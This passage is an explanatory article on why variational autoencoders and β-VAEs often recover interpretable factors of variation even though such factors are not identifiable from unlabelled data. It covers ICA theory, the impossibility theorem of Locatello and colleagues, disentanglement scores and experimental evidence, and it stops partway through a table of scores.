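# Why deep generative models recover interpretable factors despite non-identifiability

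## What does it mean for a model to recover interpretable factors?

A deep generative model is a neural network that produces new examples resembling its training data, such as photographs of faces. Many of these models generate each image from a short list of numbers, called a code. Each number is a latent variable, "latent" because the training data contain only the images and not the codes. After training, some latent variables often match properties that a person would pick out unprompted. For example, raising one might turn a face to the left and raising another might lighten the skin, although nobody labelled either property. This is surprising because many different sets of latent variables can account for the same images equally well, and most of those sets would mean nothing to a person.

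Suppose a drawing program takes the position, size and colour of a disc and paints the disc on a canvas. Each input is a factor of variation, a property that differs from picture to picture and that a person could name. Write *w* for the list of factors, *g* for the program and *x* for the finished picture, so that *x* = *g*(*w*). *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius, 2021) likewise describes the standard test datasets as the output of a rendering function applied to statistically independent factors. A generative model trained on the pictures has to build its own version of *g*, from latent variables *z* to pictures, without access to *w*. It recovers the factors if changing one latent variable moves the disc, changing another resizes it and changing a third recolours it.

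### The variational autoencoder

Most of the evidence concerns variational autoencoders (VAEs), a family of generative models that Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. A VAE trains two networks together, an encoder that maps an image to a code and a decoder that maps a code to an image. In *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, Kingma and Welling (2019) describe the encoder as an approximate inverse of the decoder.

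1. The encoder takes an image *x* and outputs two numbers for each latent variable *j*: a mean μ<sub>j</sub> and a standard deviation σ<sub>j</sub>.
2. The training program draws random noise ε<sub>j</sub> from a standard Gaussian (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1) and sets z<sub>j</sub> = μ<sub>j</sub> + σ<sub>j</sub>ε<sub>j</sub>.
3. The decoder turns the noisy code *z* into an image, and the program measures how well that image matches *x*.
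4. The program adjusts the weights of both networks slightly to improve the objective given below.

The encoder therefore assigns each image a small cloud of codes, called the posterior and written *q*(*z*|*x*), instead of a single point. In the standard design, the noise is independent across latent variables, which makes the posterior diagonal. With two latent variables, the cloud is an ellipse whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes. Kingma and Welling present the diagonal posterior as a simplification that their method does not require, but it strongly affects which latent variables a VAE learns.

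The model also needs a prior, *p*(*z*), which specifies how plausible each code is before any image is seen. The prior is usually a standard Gaussian in every latent variable, so the codes form a round cloud centred on zero. To make a new image, the model draws a code from the prior and runs the decoder on it.

Ideally, training would maximise log *p*(*x*), the log-probability that the model assigns to the real images. Computing it means adding up contributions from every possible code, which is not feasible for a neural decoder. VAEs maximise a substitute, the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

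$$\text{ELBO}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term measures reconstruction, averaged over the noise. With a Gaussian decoder of fixed variance, this is the negative squared difference between the original and decoded pixels, up to constants. The second term penalizes how far an image's cloud of codes is from the prior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence *D*<sub>KL</sub>, which is zero when two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. The ELBO is a lower bound because it equals log *p*(*x*) minus another KL divergence, between the encoder's cloud and the exact distribution of codes that could have produced *x*.

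For a diagonal posterior and a standard Gaussian prior, the penalty has a closed form:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j}\big(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - \log \sigma_j^2 - 1\big)$$

A latent variable with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image adds nothing to the penalty, but its value is pure noise. If the encoder instead outputs μ = 1 and σ = 0.1 for some image, that latent variable adds about 2.3 to the penalty, mostly from the −log σ term. Once σ is small, each further halving of the noise adds roughly another 0.7, so a VAE benefits from making a latent variable more precise only where the precision improves the reconstruction.

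Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, changed the balance between the two terms by multiplying the penalty by a number β:

$$\mathcal{L}_\beta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary VAE. Larger values force the code to carry less information, so the reconstructions may lose fine detail. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, Higgins and colleagues set β to 250 and varied one latent variable at a time while holding the rest fixed. Separate latent variables controlled the direction of the head, the emotion and the hair style. In the ordinary VAE, the latent variable that turned the head also changed the emotion, the gender and whether the person wore glasses.

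### Small changes and their directions

Explaining such results requires a way to describe how each latent variable affects the output, and for small changes the decoder's Jacobian provides one. It is a table of partial derivatives with one row per pixel and one column per latent variable. Column *i* lists how much each pixel changes when latent variable *i* increases slightly. For example, if the decoder draws a white disc on a black canvas, the column for horizontal position has positive entries along the disc's leading edge, where pixels brighten, and negative entries along its trailing edge, where they darken. The column for size has positive entries all round the rim. When the two columns are multiplied entry by entry and the products are added up, the products from the two edges cancel. The columns are therefore orthogonal, meaning they are at right angles as directions in the space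 of all possible images. A decoder has local orthogonality if the columns of its Jacobian are orthogonal to one another at every point.

The singular value decomposition expresses any matrix, such as the Jacobian, as a rotation (possibly with a reflection), then a stretch along the coordinate axes, then another rotation. In symbols, *M* = *U*Σ*V*<sup>⊤</sup>, where *V*<sup>⊤</sup> acts first, Σ holds the amounts of stretching, called singular values, and *U* acts last.

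In an example with two latent variables and two output pixels, raising z<sub>1</sub> by one moves the output by (2, 0), and raising z<sub>2</sub> by one moves it by (0, 1). A circle of codes with radius 1 then becomes an ellipse that reaches 2 units to either side and 1 unit up and down. The two columns of the decoder's matrix, (2, 0) and (0, 1), lie along the axes of the ellipse. Rotating the code by 45 degrees before the stretch produces the same ellipse, since a rotated circle is the same circle. But the columns become (1.41, 0.71) and (−1.41, 0.71), which no longer lie along the axes of the ellipse and meet at about 127 degrees.

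Orthogonal columns are thus a sign that the latent variables line up with the directions of stretching. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, state that when the singular values are all different and nonzero, the columns are orthogonal if and only if the initial rotation only reorders or flips the axes. The singular values have to differ because a circle stretched equally in every direction is still a circle, which has no preferred axes.

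Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for such axes in a cloud of data. It picks the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. If the codes in the two-pixel example come from a standard Gaussian, the outputs form an elliptical cloud with variance 4 horizontally and 1 vertically. PCA returns the horizontal direction, which accounts for 80% of the variance, followed by the vertical one. Rotating the codes beforehand doesn't change this result, because PCA uses only the outputs.

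PCA uses straight directions, but pictures of a disc moving across a canvas follow a curved path through the space of images. PCA can therefore be compared with a deep network only locally. Near any one code, the decoder behaves almost like its Jacobian, so we can ask whether the latent variables follow the Jacobian's axes of stretching.

### What counts as disentangled

Successful recovery is commonly called disentanglement. Higgins and colleagues call a representation disentangled when single latent variables respond to changes in single factors and stay relatively unaffected by changes in the others. Most of the literature uses the word this way, though *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) notes that no definition has wide agreement. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018) attempted a formal definition based on symmetry groups,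 which describe transformations such as shifting or rotating an object. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) put the condition on the decoder, requiring that varying one component of the learned code change the output exactly as varying the corresponding true factors would. All of these definitions require much more than good reconstructions.

An example from Rolínek and colleagues shows how far apart the two requirements are. Suppose an ideal code for faces holds the direction of the head *a*, the brightness of the skin *s* and the length of the hair *h*. Replace it with the following mixture:

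$$\begin{aligned} z_1 &= 0.61h + 0.25s + 0.75a \\ z_2 &= -0.61h + 0.75s + 0.25a \\ z_3 &= 0.50h + 0.61s - 0.61a \end{aligned}$$

These coefficients describe a rotation in three dimensions, which a decoder can undo without losing information. A face with *a* = 1 and *s* = *h* = 0 gets the code (0.75, 0.25, −0.61). A decoder that first undoes the rotation recovers (1, 0, 0), apart from rounding, and draws the same face as before. Every reconstruction is as good as it was, but no latent variable corresponds to a single factor any more. Raising z<sub>1</sub> by one unit now turns the head by 0.75, brightens the skin by 0.25 and lengthens the hair by 0.61.

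The prior does not identify the factors either, because an isotropic Gaussian is unchanged by rotation. Rolínek and colleagues point out that even a linear autoencoder trained on squared error, with no noise and no prior, finds the same subspace as PCA but leaves the axes within it undetermined. Rotation is the simplest case of a general impossibility result, which shows that unlabelled data cannot identify the true factors without further assumptions. When a model does recover them, something else must have favoured that solution over others that fit equally well. Anything that does so is called an inductive bias. In VAEs, the diagonal posterior is a leading candidate because it breaks the symmetry between rotated codes.

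### Test images and scores

To check whether a model has recovered the factors, researchers need to know what the factors were. They mostly use synthetic images, whose factors are the inputs to the drawing program. The two most common sets are *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) and *3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018), often written 3DShapes. Each set contains one 64-by-64-pixel image, without added noise, for every combination of its factors.

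| Dataset | Images | Factors, with the number of values of each |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 737,280, black and white | shape (3: square, ellipse, heart), scale (6), orientation (40), horizontal position (32), vertical position (32); colour is always white |
| 3DShapes | 480,000, colour | floor hue (10), wall hue (10), object hue (10), scale (8), shape (4), orientation (15) |

Every combination of factor values occurs equally often, so the factors are independent by construction. For example, knowing a heart's size doesn't help predict its position. The factors in photographs aren't guaranteed to be independent, and there is no definitive list of them.

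With the true factors known, a score can compare them with the latent variables. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, proposed the mutual information gap, or MIG. Mutual information, *I*(z<sub>j</sub>; v<sub>k</sub>), measures how much knowing latent variable z<sub>j</sub> reduces uncertainty about factor v<sub>k</sub>. The total uncertainty about the factor is its entropy, *H*(v<sub>k</sub>). For each factor, MIG takes the latent variable with the most information about it, subtracts the information held by the runner-up, and divides by the entropy. It then averages over all *K* factors:

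$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{H(v_k)}\Big(I(z_{j^{(k)}}; v_k) - \max_{j \neq j^{(k)}} I(z_j; v_k)\Big), \qquad j^{(k)} = \arg\max_j I(z_j; v_k)$$

The result lies between 0 and 1. In a simple example, a disc is either on the left (*p* = −1) or on the right (*p* = 1), and either small (*s* = −1) or large (*s* = 1), with all four combinations equally likely. Each factor has an entropy of one bit. The table compares three noiseless codes.

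| Code | Bits about position in z<sub>1</sub>, z<sub>2</sub> | Bits about size in z<sub>1</sub>, z<sub>2</sub> | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned: z<sub>1</sub> = *p*, z<sub>2</sub> = *s* | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| Partly mixed: z<sub>1</sub> = *p*, z<sub>2</sub> = *p* + *s* | 1, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rotated by 45° and rescaled: z<sub>1</sub> = *p* + *s*, z<sub>2</sub> = *s* − *p* | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |

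The halves arise because *p* + *s* determines both factors when it equals 2 or −2, which happens half the time, and gives no information about either one alone when it equals 0. A decoder could reconstruct the picture perfectly from any of the three codes, because z<sub>1</sub> and z<sub>2</sub> together determine it, yet their MIG scores range from the maximum to the minimum. Chen and colleagues used the gap rather than the top value alone partly to give low scores to rotated codes and partly to lower the scores of codes that store the same factor twice.

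*A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) introduced DCI, another common score, which has three parts. Disentanglement measures whether each latent variable helps to predict only one factor, completeness measures whether predicting each factor takes only one latent variable, and informativeness measures how accurately the whole code predicts the factors.

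A VAE can have a sensible code and still score lower on MIG because of how it represents orientation. Orientation in dSprites runs through a full circle, and Eastwood and Williams point out that a single latent variable with an ordinary Gaussian prior cannot represent a circular factor accurately. In their experiments, several latent variables resembled sines and cosines of an object's viewing angle. Spreading orientation over several latent variables in this way lowers a VAE's MIG score. MIG scores are also not strictly comparable when they are computed differently. Chen and colleagues used the noisy codes, whereas *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) uses the encoder's means, taken from 10,000 images and sorted into 20 bins per latent variable.

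A code can also have a low MIG because it carries almost no information. *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* (2026) shows that MIG and two similar scores depend on how strongly the encoder's output responds to its input, and that they stop being meaningful as the latent variables lose information. This matters most for β-VAEs, because a large β pushes the code to carry less information. The two cases can be distinguished by checking the individual mutual informations. In the rotated code above, the best latent variable for each factor still holds half a bit of information about it, while in a nearly empty code it holds almost none.

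## Why should recovery be impossible without extra assumptions?

In linear models, the Gaussian prior is the whole problem, and a prior of some other shape would identify the factors. Changing the shape of the prior isn't enough for deep networks, because a nonlinear decoder can compensate for much more than a rotation like the one in the face code example.

### What identifiable means

Statisticians call a model identifiable when the distribution of the data fixes its parameters. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, treat a model as a family of distributions *P*<sub>θ</sub>, one for each parameter setting θ. The model is identifiable if different settings always give different distributions:

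$$P_{\theta_1} = P_{\theta_2} \;\Rightarrow\; \theta_1 = \theta_2$$

Their example of a model that fails this test is a simulated coin. A computer draws a number from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ and reports heads if the number is positive. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so μ = 1 with σ = 2 and μ = 3 with σ = 6 both give heads 69% of the time. Even with infinitely many tosses, no estimation method could distinguish the two settings, because both produce heads with the same probability.

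In a generative model of pictures, θ consists of the decoder and the distribution of the latent variables. Requiring a unique θ would be too strict, because pictures don't determine whether size should be the first latent variable or the second, or whether a model should store the disc's radius or its logarithm. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats two models as equivalent if reordering the latent variables and applying a separate invertible function to each one turns the first model into the second. By this standard, a code that holds (log size, position) has recovered (position, size), but a code that holds (position + size, position − size) has not.

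### Linear mixtures

Independent component analysis (ICA) is the branch of statistics that studies when such recovery is possible. *Independent component analysis, A new concept?* (Comon, 1994) defined it as the search for a linear transformation that makes the components of the data as independent as possible. ICA models the data as *x* = *Aw*, where *w* holds independent factors (called sources in this field) and *A* is an unknown invertible matrix. A standard application is separating the voices of several people talking in a room with several microphones, where each microphone records a different weighted sum of the voices and the weights are unknown.

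The data can never determine a factor's scale, because doubling the factor and halving the matching column of *A* leaves every recording unchanged. The data also can't determine the factor's sign or its place in the order. In the linear case, changes to scale, sign and order are the only harmless ones.

Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja (2001), in the textbook *Independent Component Analysis*, use a picture to show how a mixing matrix can sometimes be recovered from mixed data. Two independent factors, each uniform over the same interval, fill a square when plotted against each other. A mixing matrix with columns (5, 10) and (10, 2) turns the square into a parallelogram whose edges point along those columns. Someone who saw only the mixed data could read the columns off the edges, up to scale and order.

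Two Gaussian factors form a round cloud instead. Mixing can stretch the cloud into an ellipse, and PCA can find the ellipse's axes and rescale it until it is round again, a step known as whitening. After whitening, only an orthogonal matrix remains unknown, which is a rotation, perhaps with a reflection. For ten factors, the original matrix has 100 unknown entries and whitening leaves 45 unknown angles. Whitening two uniform factors yields a square whose tilt shows the missing angle, but the density of the whitened Gaussian cloud depends only on the distance from the centre, so the angle cannot be recovered from the data.

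The 2023 review by Hyvärinen and colleagues contains a short proof that non-Gaussian factors are recoverable when their densities are smooth. It is easiest to follow with two factors of unit variance. Suppose a rotation by an angle θ produced new coordinates that were also independent. The logarithm of their joint density would then be a function of the first coordinate plus a function of the second, and its mixed second derivative would be zero everywhere. Working out that derivative gives

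$$\big(d_1(w_1) - d_2(w_2)\big)\,\sin\theta\cos\theta = 0 \quad \text{for all } w_1, w_2,$$

where *d*<sub>i</sub> is the second derivative of the log-density of factor *i*. For a standard Gaussian, the log-density is −*w*²/2 plus a constant, so *d* equals −1 everywhere. If both factors are Gaussian, the bracket vanishes and any angle is allowed. If at least one is not, its *d* varies from place to place, and some pair of values makes the bracket nonzero. The angle must then be a multiple of 90 degrees, which only swaps or flips the axes.

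Linear ICA is thus identifiable when at most one factor is Gaussian. The general proof, which also covers densities with sharp edges such as the uniform density, rests on the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. Under this theorem, as restated in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021), two linear combinations of independent variables can be independent of each other only if every variable that appears in both is Gaussian. When several factors are Gaussian, ICA still recovers the non-Gaussian ones but leaves the Gaussian ones mixed with each other.

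### Nonlinear mixtures

When a drawing program moves a disc across a canvas, the pixels change in a way that no weighted sum of position and size can reproduce, so the model has to be *x* = *g*(*w*) with a nonlinear *g*. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that if *g* can be any smooth invertible function, there are always infinitely many sets of independent components that fit the data. Their proof generalises a construction that Darmois published in the early 1950s. For two observed variables, the construction works as follows.

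1. Replace *x*<sub>1</sub> with its percentile, *y*<sub>1</sub> = *P*(*X*<sub>1</sub> ≤ *x*<sub>1</sub>), which is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace *x*<sub>2</sub> with its percentile among data points that have the same *x*<sub>1</sub>, so that *y*<sub>2</sub> = *P*(*X*<sub>2</sub> ≤ *x*<sub>2</sub> | *X*<sub>1</sub> = *x*<sub>1</sub>).
3. If there are more variables, continue in the same way, comparing each one only with data points that match on all the earlier ones.

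Suppose the data are people's heights and weights. Then *y*<sub>1</sub> is a person's height percentile, and *y*<sub>2</sub> is the person's weight percentile among people of exactly that height. At every height, *y*<sub>2</sub> is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so knowing *y*<sub>1</sub> doesn't help predict it. The two numbers are therefore independent, and together they determine height and weight. But the recipe produces such a pair no matter what caused people's heights and weights, so the independence of *y*<sub>1</sub> and *y*<sub>2</sub> is no evidence that they are the causes.

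A case with known factors shows how badly the construction can miss. Let *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let the data be *x*<sub>1</sub> = *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> = *w*<sub>1</sub> − *w*<sub>2</sub>. As long as the sum is at most 1, the construction gives

$$y_1 = \frac{(w_1 + w_2)^2}{2}, \qquad y_2 = \frac{w_1}{w_1 + w_2},$$

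and a mirrored formula applies above 1. The factors (0.2, 0.6) become (0.32, 0.25). Raising only *w*<sub>1</sub>, to 0.4, gives (0.5, 0.4), so both components have moved. Yet *y*<sub>1</sub> and *y*<sub>2</sub> are exactly as independent, and exactly as uniform, as *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub>. Linear ICA would have recovered the true factors from these very data, because the mixture is linear and the factors are uniform. The wrong answer becomes available only once nonlinear functions are allowed.

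This construction is also only one of many wrong answers. Starting with *x*<sub>2</sub> instead of *x*<sub>1</sub> gives another, and so does applying any invertible matrix to the data first. Since *y*<sub>1</sub> depends on *x*<sub>1</sub> alone, *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) draws the absurd conclusion that any observed variable could count as an independent component if independence were the only criterion. For pictures, this would make the brightness of a single pixel a candidate factor. Gresele and colleagues add that the construction yields independent components even when the true factors were dependent, so finding such components does not confirm that the factors were independent.

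The linear proof fails here because it relies on one matrix applying everywhere. In their textbook, Hyvärinen and colleagues describe an argument by Lin that makes this precise. Independence of the factors imposes a set of equations on the mixing matrix at each data point. In a linear mixture, the equations from different points all constrain the same matrix, and two points can be enough to solve for it. In a nonlinear mixture, the Jacobian of *g* takes the place of the matrix and can differ at every point, so each point adds new unknowns along with its equations.

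Researchers have restored identifiability by restricting *g* to narrower classes of functions, as *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) does, or by using extra information such as time stamps or class labels. An ordinary VAE trained on shuffled, unlabelled pictures has neither this restriction nor the extra information.

### The impossibility theorem for disentanglement

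Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, brought this result to the study of disentanglement. Their theorem takes any two or more independent factors with a joint density *p*(*w*) = ∏<sub>i</sub> *p*(*w*<sub>i</sub>). It states that there are infinitely many one-to-one functions *f*, from the range of the factors onto itself, with two properties:

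- *f*(*w*) has exactly the same distribution as *w*;
- ∂*f*<sub>i</sub>/∂*w*<sub>j</sub> is nonzero for every *i* and *j*, at almost every point.

By the second property, changing any one factor changes every coordinate of *f*(*w*), which is as far from disentangled as a code can be.

The proof builds *f* explicitly. A rotation can mix all the coordinates, but it preserves only round distributions. For example, rotating a square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, whose coordinates are dependent because when one is at its maximum, the other must be zero. Locatello and colleagues avoid this problem by making the distribution round before they rotate it.

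1. Replace each factor with its percentile, using its cumulative distribution function *F*<sub>i</sub>. The results are independent and uniform.
2. Turn each percentile into the matching value of a standard Gaussian, using Φ<sup>−1</sup>, the inverse of the Gaussian's cumulative distribution function. The factors now form a round cloud.
3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix *R* that has no zero entries. The cloud as a whole looks the same, but each new coordinate mixes all the old ones.
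4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, which returns each coordinate to its original range and distribution.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 act on each coordinate separately, so all the mixing comes from *R*. By the chain rule, each partial derivative of *f* is the corresponding entry of *R* multiplied by positive numbers. Since *R* has no zero entries, none of these derivatives is ever zero. There are infinitely many suitable matrices, so there are infinitely many such functions *f*.

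Take a disc whose position *w*<sub>1</sub> and size *w*<sub>2</sub> are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Step 1 then changes nothing. With a rotation of 45 degrees, the whole function is

$$f_1 = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(w_1) - \Phi^{-1}(w_2)}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad f_2 = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(w_1) + \Phi^{-1}(w_2)}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

The value 0.84 makes this easy to work out by hand because it corresponds to a Gaussian value of 1, and 0.5 corresponds to 0.

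| Disc | Position, size | Gaussian values | After rotation | Entangled code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central, medium | 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Further right, medium | 0.84, 0.50 | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.76, 0.76 |
| Central, larger | 0.50, 0.84 | 0, 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | 0.24, 0.76 |
| Further right, larger | 0.84, 0.84 | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 | 0.50, 0.92 |

Moving the disc to the right raises both coordinates of the entangled code. Enlarging it lowers the first and raises the second. But over the whole dataset, the two coordinates are independent and uniform, just as position and size are. Someone with only the entangled codes would see an evenly filled square with no tilt to correct.

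The two codes belong to two complete generative models. The first samples *w* uniformly and applies the drawing program *g*. The second samples *z* uniformly and applies *g*(*f*<sup>−1</sup>(*z*)), which converts the entangled code back to position and size before drawing. Each picture is equally likely under both models. A learned code that is perfectly disentangled with respect to the first model is entangled with respect to the second, and the pictures provide no evidence of which model made them.

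The theorem requires factors that vary continuously, whereas those in dSprites and 3DShapes take a finite number of values. The problem remains with discrete factors. In the earlier example of a disc with two positions and two sizes, the code (*p*, *ps*) has coordinates that are independent and evenly split, like the original factors. The second coordinate is positive when position and size have the same sign and negative otherwise, so on its own it gives no information about either.

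The theorem covers only priors that treat the latent variables as independent, but Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result to hold for other priors. Gresele and colleagues argue that it does, because the Darmois construction also works for dependent factors. They conclude that no fixed prior, with or without independence, is sufficient for identifiability when the observations are separate, unordered samples.

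### Rotating a VAE

The standard VAE has a Gaussian prior, so it has the old linear problem as well as the nonlinear one. Rotating the latent space is enough to produce a different solution that fits equally well, without converting to percentiles. Rolínek and colleagues proved that rotation changes neither the likelihood nor the general form of the ELBO.

Let *U* be any rotation matrix, and give the VAE a new decoder that first applies *U*<sup>⊤</sup>, the reverse rotation, and then decodes as before. The probability of an image under the new model is

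$$p_U(x) = \int p(z)\,p(x|U^\top z)\,dz = \int p(Uz)\,p(x|z)\,dz = \int p(z)\,p(x|z)\,dz = p(x).$$

The second step renames *U*<sup>⊤</sup>*z* as *z*, which is allowed because a rotation does not change volumes. The third holds because the prior density depends only on distance from the centre, and *Uz* is as far from the centre as *z*. Training by exact maximum likelihood would therefore not favour one orientation of the latent space over another.

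The ELBO also involves the encoder, which has to rotate its clouds of codes by *U* to match. The reconstruction term stays the same because the decoder reverses the rotation before drawing. For the penalty, let the encoder output a Gaussian cloud with mean μ and any covariance matrix Σ. With *d* latent variables, the KL divergence from the standard Gaussian prior is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{2}\big(\|\mu\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma - \log\det\Sigma - d\big).$$

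Rotation changes μ to *U*μ and Σ to *U*Σ*U*<sup>⊤</sup>. It doesn't change the length of μ, the trace of Σ (the sum of its diagonal entries) or the determinant of Σ, so the penalty stays the same. Because rotation leaves each of the objective's two terms unchanged, it also leaves the objective unchanged when the penalty is multiplied by β.

This argument fails for the encoders that people actually use. Suppose the noise has variance 0.01 in the first latent variable and 0.25 in the second, independently. Rotating the cloud by 45 degrees gives

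$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.01 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0.13 & -0.12 \\ -0.12 & 0.13 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The trace is still 0.26 and the determinant still 0.0025, as the formula requires. But the noise in the two latent variables is now correlated, and an encoder with a diagonal posterior can only output matrices with zeros off the diagonal. It must therefore output a different cloud, which changes the ELBO. The likelihood does not change, because it doesn't involve the encoder. So if training a VAE favors one orientation over another, the difference comes entirely from the gap between the ELBO and log *p*(*x*), which depends on how well a diagonal cloud can match the exact distribution of codes behind each image.

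### What the theorem leaves open

The impossibility theorem shows that disentangled and entangled models can fit the data distribution equally well, but not that training is equally likely to arrive at either. Locatello and colleagues make the same distinction, and say that recovery may be possible in practice if real data have structure that a suitable inductive bias can exploit. The journal version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, repeats the theorem and this qualification.

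Suppose a statistician studying the simulated coin always assumes that σ = 1. On seeing 69% heads, the statistician will report μ = 0.5 every time, even though the model is not identifiable. That answer is correct only if the programmer used σ = 1. In the same way, a training procedure could settle on the same orientation of the latent space in every run and still be wrong about the factors. Recovery requires both a learner biased toward one solution and data whose true factors match that solution. This is why Locatello and colleagues conclude that inductive biases are necessary on both the models and the datasets.

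Networks might favor the disentangled solution over the entangled disc code because it is easier to represent, since the decoder for the disc code has to compute *f*<sup>−1</sup> before it can draw anything. This explanation is much less plausible for a rotation. A typical decoder begins by multiplying the code by a matrix of weights *W*, and replacing *W* with *WU*<sup>⊤</sup> absorbs the rotation completely. The rotated network has the same number of layers and weights as the original.

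Luck isn't a good explanation either. If training set the orientation of two latent variables at random, they would come within 5 degrees of the true axes about one time in nine, and the odds would fall quickly with each further latent variable. Yet the β-VAE that Higgins and colleagues trained on celebrity photographs separated several recognisable properties at once. Something other than fit to the data must have determined those axes, and we would still need to explain why they match properties that people have names for. A few striking examples could also be a biased sample of many runs, which is why Locatello and colleagues followed their proof with an experiment on more than 12,000 trained models.

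## How often do VAEs recover the factors in practice?

The claim that VAEs recover the factors of variation could mean three things, and the evidence for each is different. There is good evidence that some training runs succeed. There is little direct evidence about whether the average run does better than a plain autoencoder, which has no noise and no prior. Most of the evidence is against trusting the result of a single run.

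### The original demonstrations

Besides the celebrity photographs, Higgins and colleagues trained β-VAEs on 3D faces (with β = 20) and 3D chairs (with β = 5). On the faces, the ordinary VAE separated lighting from elevation, but it turned the head from side to side less smoothly than the β-VAE and over a narrower range of angles. On the chairs, the ordinary VAE mixed a chair's width with its viewing angle and leg style, whereas the β-VAE had a separate latent variable for each. The β-VAE also drew an armchair with the round base of an office chair, although the dataset contained no such chair.

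Judging these results meant looking at pictures. To get a number, Higgins and colleagues devised a test on dSprites that later papers call the BetaVAE score:

1. Choose a factor at random, such as size.
2. Draw pairs of images that share the same size but otherwise differ at random.
3. Encode both images of each pair, take the absolute difference between the encoder's means for each latent variable, and average the differences over the pairs.
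4. Train a linear classifier to tell from these averages which factor the images shared. The score is the classifier's accuracy.

If one latent variable tracks only size, its average difference will be close to zero whenever size is the shared factor, so the classifier can easily identify that factor. The test used four factors (horizontal position, vertical position, size and orientation), so random guessing would give 25% accuracy.

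| Code | BetaVAE score on dSprites |
|---|---|
| True factors | 100% |
| β-VAE, β = 4 | 99.2% |
| PCA, first ten components | 84.9% |
| Ordinary VAE | 61.6% |
| Raw pixels | 45.8% |
| Untrained VAE | 44.1% |
| Linear ICA | 42.0% |

The β-VAE's score is almost perfect even though it used two latent variables for orientation, because the classifier can use both. MIG would have given the same code a lower score.

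The 99.2% also comes from only the better runs. Higgins and colleagues trained each model with ten seeds, scored each run three times and discarded the lower half of the thirty scores to exclude a few runs that had diverged. No single value of β worked for every model. Codes were entangled when β was too low or too high, and models with more latent variables needed a larger β. Higgins and colleagues recommended choosing β using labels or, without labels, by looking at how each latent variable changes the pictures, and both methods rely on someone who already knows what a good factor looks like.

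These results show that some runs succeed, but they are less informative about the average run. Neither Higgins and colleagues nor Locatello and colleagues, in their much larger study, trained a plain autoencoder. The closest substitute for one is PCA, which beat the ordinary VAE by 23 percentage points, partly because it represented position well. A linear classifier identified an object's position from the PCA code about 60% of the time, compared with about 51% for the β-VAE and 18% for the ordinary VAE. PCA did badly on orientation, at 6% compared with 20% for the β-VAE.

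The β-VAE clearly beat PCA on the BetaVAE score, but the comparison leaves out half of the β-VAE's scores. If the discarded scores were no better than the ordinary VAE's, the β-VAE's average over all its scores would be about 80%, below PCA's. Nothing suggests they were that low, but the published figures don't rule it out.

### An experiment with every run included

Locatello and colleagues fixed their design in advance and kept every run. They compared six methods, each of which changes the VAE objective:

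- β-VAE multiplies the penalty term by β.
- AnnealedVAE starts with a tight limit on how much information the code carries and gradually relaxes it.
- FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise total correlation, a measure of statistical dependence among the latent variables that is zero when they are independent.
- DIP-VAE-I penalises correlations between the encoder's means, and DIP-VAE-II penalises correlations between the noisy codes.

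Locatello and colleagues tried six values of the setting that controls how strongly each method applies its change to the VAE. For β-VAE, the values were 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 16, where 1 gives the ordinary VAE. They trained each of the six methods at each value with 50 seeds on seven datasets, which makes 6 × 6 × 50 × 7 = 12,600 models. All the models used the same convolutional network and optimiser, with ten latent variables and 300,000 training steps.

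Four of the datasets were dSprites, 3DShapes, Cars3D (images of cars) and SmallNORB (images of toys). The other three were harder versions of dSprites, with randomly coloured shapes, a background of random noise, or a background cut from Munch's painting *The Scream*. Six scores rated each model:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| BetaVAE | How accurately a linear classifier identifies the factor that a set of images shares |
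| FactorVAE | The same, but using a majority vote based on which latent variable varies least |
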